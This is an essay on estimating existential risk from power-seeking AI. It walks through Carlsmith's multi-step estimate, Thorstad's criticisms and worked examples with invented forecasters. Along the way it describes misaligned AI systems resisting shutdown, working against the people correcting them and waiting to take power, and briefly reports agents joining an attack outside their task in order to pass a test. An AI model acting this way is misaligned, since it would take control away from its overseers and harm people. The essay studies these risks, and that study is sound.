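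An estimate of total risk has to use the same definition of "catastrophe" throughout. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, an online article, reports a 2022 forecasting study in which the median expert gave a 12 percent chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within five years, but a 3 percent chance that it would kill everyone. For superforecasters, people with a good record on short-term geopolitical questions, the figures were 2 percent and 0.4 percent.

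### Two people, one objection

Suppose Maria and Tom both think an explosion has a 50 percent chance of happening and would carry a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. They disagree about the risk if there is no explosion. Maria puts it at 10 percent because she thinks the copies could unite and gain control through people. Tom puts it at 0.2 percent because he thinks they would stay divided and dependent on human workers. Then both read the objections and lower their estimate of the chance of an explosion to 10 percent.

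| | Risk without an explosion | Total risk before | Total risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 10% | 50% × 20% + 50% × 10% = 15% | 10% × 20% + 90% × 10% = 11% |
| Tom | 0.2% | 50% × 20% + 50% × 0.2% = 10.1% | 10% × 20% + 90% × 0.2% = 2.2% |

The same objection removes about a quarter of Maria's total and almost four-fifths of Tom's. At first their totals looked similar, because the danger from an explosion made up most of both. Once they agree that an explosion is unlikely, Maria's total is five times Tom's. More evidence about chips or research productivity won't make their estimates agree, since even a proof that an explosion is impossible would leave Maria's at 10 percent and Tom's at 0.2 percent.

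The fall in total risk equals the fall in the chance of an explosion multiplied by the gap between the risk with an explosion and the risk with slow progress. For Maria that is 40 percent of 10 percentage points, or 4 points. If slow progress were as dangerous as an explosion, the gap would be zero and the objections would not change the total. If slow progress were more dangerous, perhaps because misaligned systems stayed in use for decades, the objections would raise the total.

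### Why the terms move together

Maria's calculation keeps the risk without an explosion at 10 percent while the chance of an explosion falls. That may be a mistake, because that risk depends on which other outcomes become more likely.

Suppose her 10 percent comes from a 50 percent chance that human-level AI arrives without an explosion and a 20 percent risk of catastrophe if it does. For simplicity, assume also that any explosion would produce human-level AI and that there is no risk without human-level AI. The objections lower the probability of an explosion by 40 percentage points. The table shows how her estimate of total risk depends on which outcomes gain those points.

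| | Explosion | Human-level AI, no explosion | No human-level AI | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the objections | 50% | 25% | 25% | 15% |
| Bottlenecks only slow AI after human level | 10% | 65% | 25% | 15% |
| Half and half | 10% | 45% | 45% | 11% |
| Bottlenecks keep AI below human level | 10% | 25% | 65% | 7% |

Her original answer of 11 percent is correct only if the 40 points split evenly. If the bottlenecks take effect only after AI reaches human level, her total doesn't fall at all, because she considers human-level AI equally dangerous with or without an explosion. The distinction hardly matters for Tom, whose total is between 2.1 and 2.3 percent by the same reasoning.

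Bottlenecks may also limit what human-level AI can do, for example by making it harder to invent weapons. If this halved Maria's 20 percent risk from human-level AI without an explosion, her total in the second row would be 8.5 percent instead of 15. But that 20 percent should already allow for the extra time that slower progress gives people. She should lower it further only if the evidence suggests that progress will be slower, or AI weaker, than she had assumed.

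Slow progress in what Tadepalli calls efficiency, the amount of research that AI can do with the same computers, would affect both terms by making an explosion less likely and leaving fewer copies to threaten anyone. But AI could still learn to do more kinds of tasks, so human-level systems might arrive anyway, in smaller numbers. In his simulations, knowing the rate of efficiency progress would resolve 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs would resolve 24 percent.

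Evidence of rapid research automation should raise the estimate of total risk. If AI did most of the research at a leading company next year, Maria should think an explosion more likely. She should also expect human-level AI sooner, with less time to prepare, even if no explosion followed. Raising the chance of an explosion from 50 to 70 percent would by itself take her total from 15 to 17 percent. If she also raised her estimate of the risk without an explosion from 10 to 15 percent, her total would be 18.5 percent.

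### Carlsmith's estimate

Maria's and Tom's numbers are invented, but Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) gives a published estimate without a premise about an intelligence explosion. He writes that he focuses less than some others on extremely rapid progress, self-improvement and a single actor dominating the world.

The systems Carlsmith has in mind outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. They also make plans and understand what they could gain from having power over people. Such a system would be better than human-level AI in some fields but might be worse in others. He gives each step a probability assuming that all the earlier steps have happened.

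| What has to be true by 2070 | Probability, given the steps above | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in such ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
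| This grows until practically all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounds the result to 5 percent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent, but he didn't publish new numbers for the report's separate steps.

Carlsmith warns readers not to put much weight on the exact figure. Low and high probabilities for the premises give totals from about 1 to about 40 percent, and his own central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He also sees problems with multiplying so many probabilities. People may not fully imagine the earlier premises being true when they judge the later ones, and so treat the premises as less connected than they are. Most people also hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises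 tends to lower the total. And a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. As a partial check, he rewrote the argument with three premises and again got about 5 percent.

Some of the inputs are also out of date. After five years of rapid progress, 65 percent looks low for the first step. Raising it to 95 percent without changing the other inputs would give a total of about 7.5 percent.

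Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate covers both fast and slow progress, so it shouldn't be used as the risk without an intelligence explosion, even though his argument doesn't require one. He thinks rapid progress would leave less time to correct failures and would make a short lead over competitors more valuable. With slower progress, he says it is far from certain that trillion-dollar damage would grow into the disempowerment of humanity. But he gives a single figure of 40 percent for that step, with no separate estimate for slow progress.

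The missing number greatly affects how much the total falls. If rapid and gradual progress are equally likely once the first four steps have happened, Carlsmith's 40 percent could be an average of 50 percent for rapid progress and 30 percent for gradual progress. Ruling out rapid progress would then lower his total from 5.1 to 3.9 percent. But the 40 percent could also be an average of 75 and 5 percent, in which case the total would fall to 0.6 percent. Both calculations assume that the pace of progress doesn't affect the other steps, although Carlsmith expects early warnings to help people avoid very damaging failures.

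### From a trillion dollars to permanent disempowerment

Thorstad questions the same step when he complains that Carlsmith says too little about how AI systems would permanently disempower humanity. A trillion dollars of damage, which Carlsmith compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas, falls far short of permanent disempowerment. Carlsmith also cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. That is sixteen times the required damage, and the pandemic did not permanently disempower humanity.

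Carlsmith would reply that AI systems that sought power would work against the people trying to stop them, which a virus or a hurricane doesn't try to do. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to prevent the cleanup. The AI systems might also learn from failed attempts.

Yet he accepts that people might contain a series of increasingly serious failures. High-profile accidents helped lead countries like the US to use much less nuclear power, and people have so far avoided human cloning. Efforts to correct the failures could fall short if safe systems cost more or worked less well than risky ones, because careful developers would fall behind. Misaligned systems might also wait until damage caused by other systems made trying to take power worth the risk.

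These are good reasons to take the step seriously, but they don't show that its probability is 40 percent rather than 10. At 10 percent, Carlsmith's total would be 1.3 percent.

Thorstad has since criticised the earlier steps too. He argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that power could be useful for many goals without many systems pursuing it, let alone pursuing it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Misalignment can also be harmless, as it would be in a system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much.

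Thorstad also doubts that anyone can get a probability of power-seeking by counting possible goals. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in a certain mathematical model, agents usually do better by keeping their options open. Being switched off removes nearly all options, so most ways of shuffling rewards among outcomes favour staying on. Thorstad replies that training doesn't shuffle goals at random. A man who sees an old lady waiting to cross the road could help, rob, blackmail or murder her, but adding crimes to the list doesn't make him more likely to commit one.

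Part of Thorstad's case is that language models understand moral limits. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible reasons. But an answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what a system will do during a difficult task. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents joined an attack that they recognised as outside their task. They did so only to pass a test, so the incident doesn't refute Thorstad's main point.

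This criticism applies with or without an explosion, so it can lower both risks in the formula. If Maria halved both because of it, her total would fall from 15 to 7.5 percent. That is a bigger drop than when she judged an explosion much less likely, which lowered her total from 15 to 11 percent.

### Does a small remaining risk still matter?

Tom's total is 2.2 percent, and it would be 0.2 percent if he ruled out an explosion completely. According to Bales and colleagues, some theorists consider an AI catastrophe unlikely but think even small chances of disaster are worth understanding and reducing. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* reports that the researcher Ben Garfinkel puts the existential risk from power-seeking AI by 2070 at 0.4 percent, yet believes it justifies major efforts.

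This view doesn't require any special concern for the distant future. If the catastrophe killed all 8 billion people alive, a 0.2 percent chance of it would mean 16 million expected deaths. If a charity can save a life for $5,000, $1 billion saves 200,000 lives. Spending it on AI safety would save as many lives, on average, if it removed one-eightieth of the 0.2 percent risk. If the risk were 10 percent, removing one part in 4,000 would be enough. Nobody knows whether a billion dollars would achieve either, and the comparison is less favourable to AI safety if most people would survive the catastrophe.

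Thorstad draws the opposite lesson in his paper on power-seeking. He argues that the case for existential risk from AI must be strong enough to justify the attention it gets from governments and donors, and that both leading arguments for it now face serious challenges. If the danger is less likely than people thought, poverty, global health and climate change become more attractive causes by comparison. A very small estimate is also hard to defend. Someone who says 0.2 percent may have no better reason for that number than for 0.02 percent, and at 0.02 percent safety spending would be only a tenth as valuable.

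Thorstad (2022) argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that high estimates of existential risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it, which is a further complication for people who care mainly about the distant future. Suppose the risk is the same in every century and every century that humanity survives is equally valuable. Surviving this century is then worth five centuries on average if the risk is 20 percent a century, and 500 if it is 0.2 percent. Removing a hundredth of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by 0.2 percentage points in the first case and 0.002 percentage points in the second, so the expected gain in both is a hundredth of a century, or one year.

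That result depends on the risk never falling. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, suggests a 5 or 10 percent chance that something such as a benign superintelligence or the settlement of space will secure humanity's long-term survival. Suppose the chance is 5 percent and a secure future would last a million years. Removing a hundredth of a 20 percent risk this century would then add about a hundred years to humanity's future on average, while removing a hundredth of a 0.2 percent risk would add about two. On these assumptions, the size of the risk matters a lot, and Maria has much more reason than Tom to make AI safety a priority.
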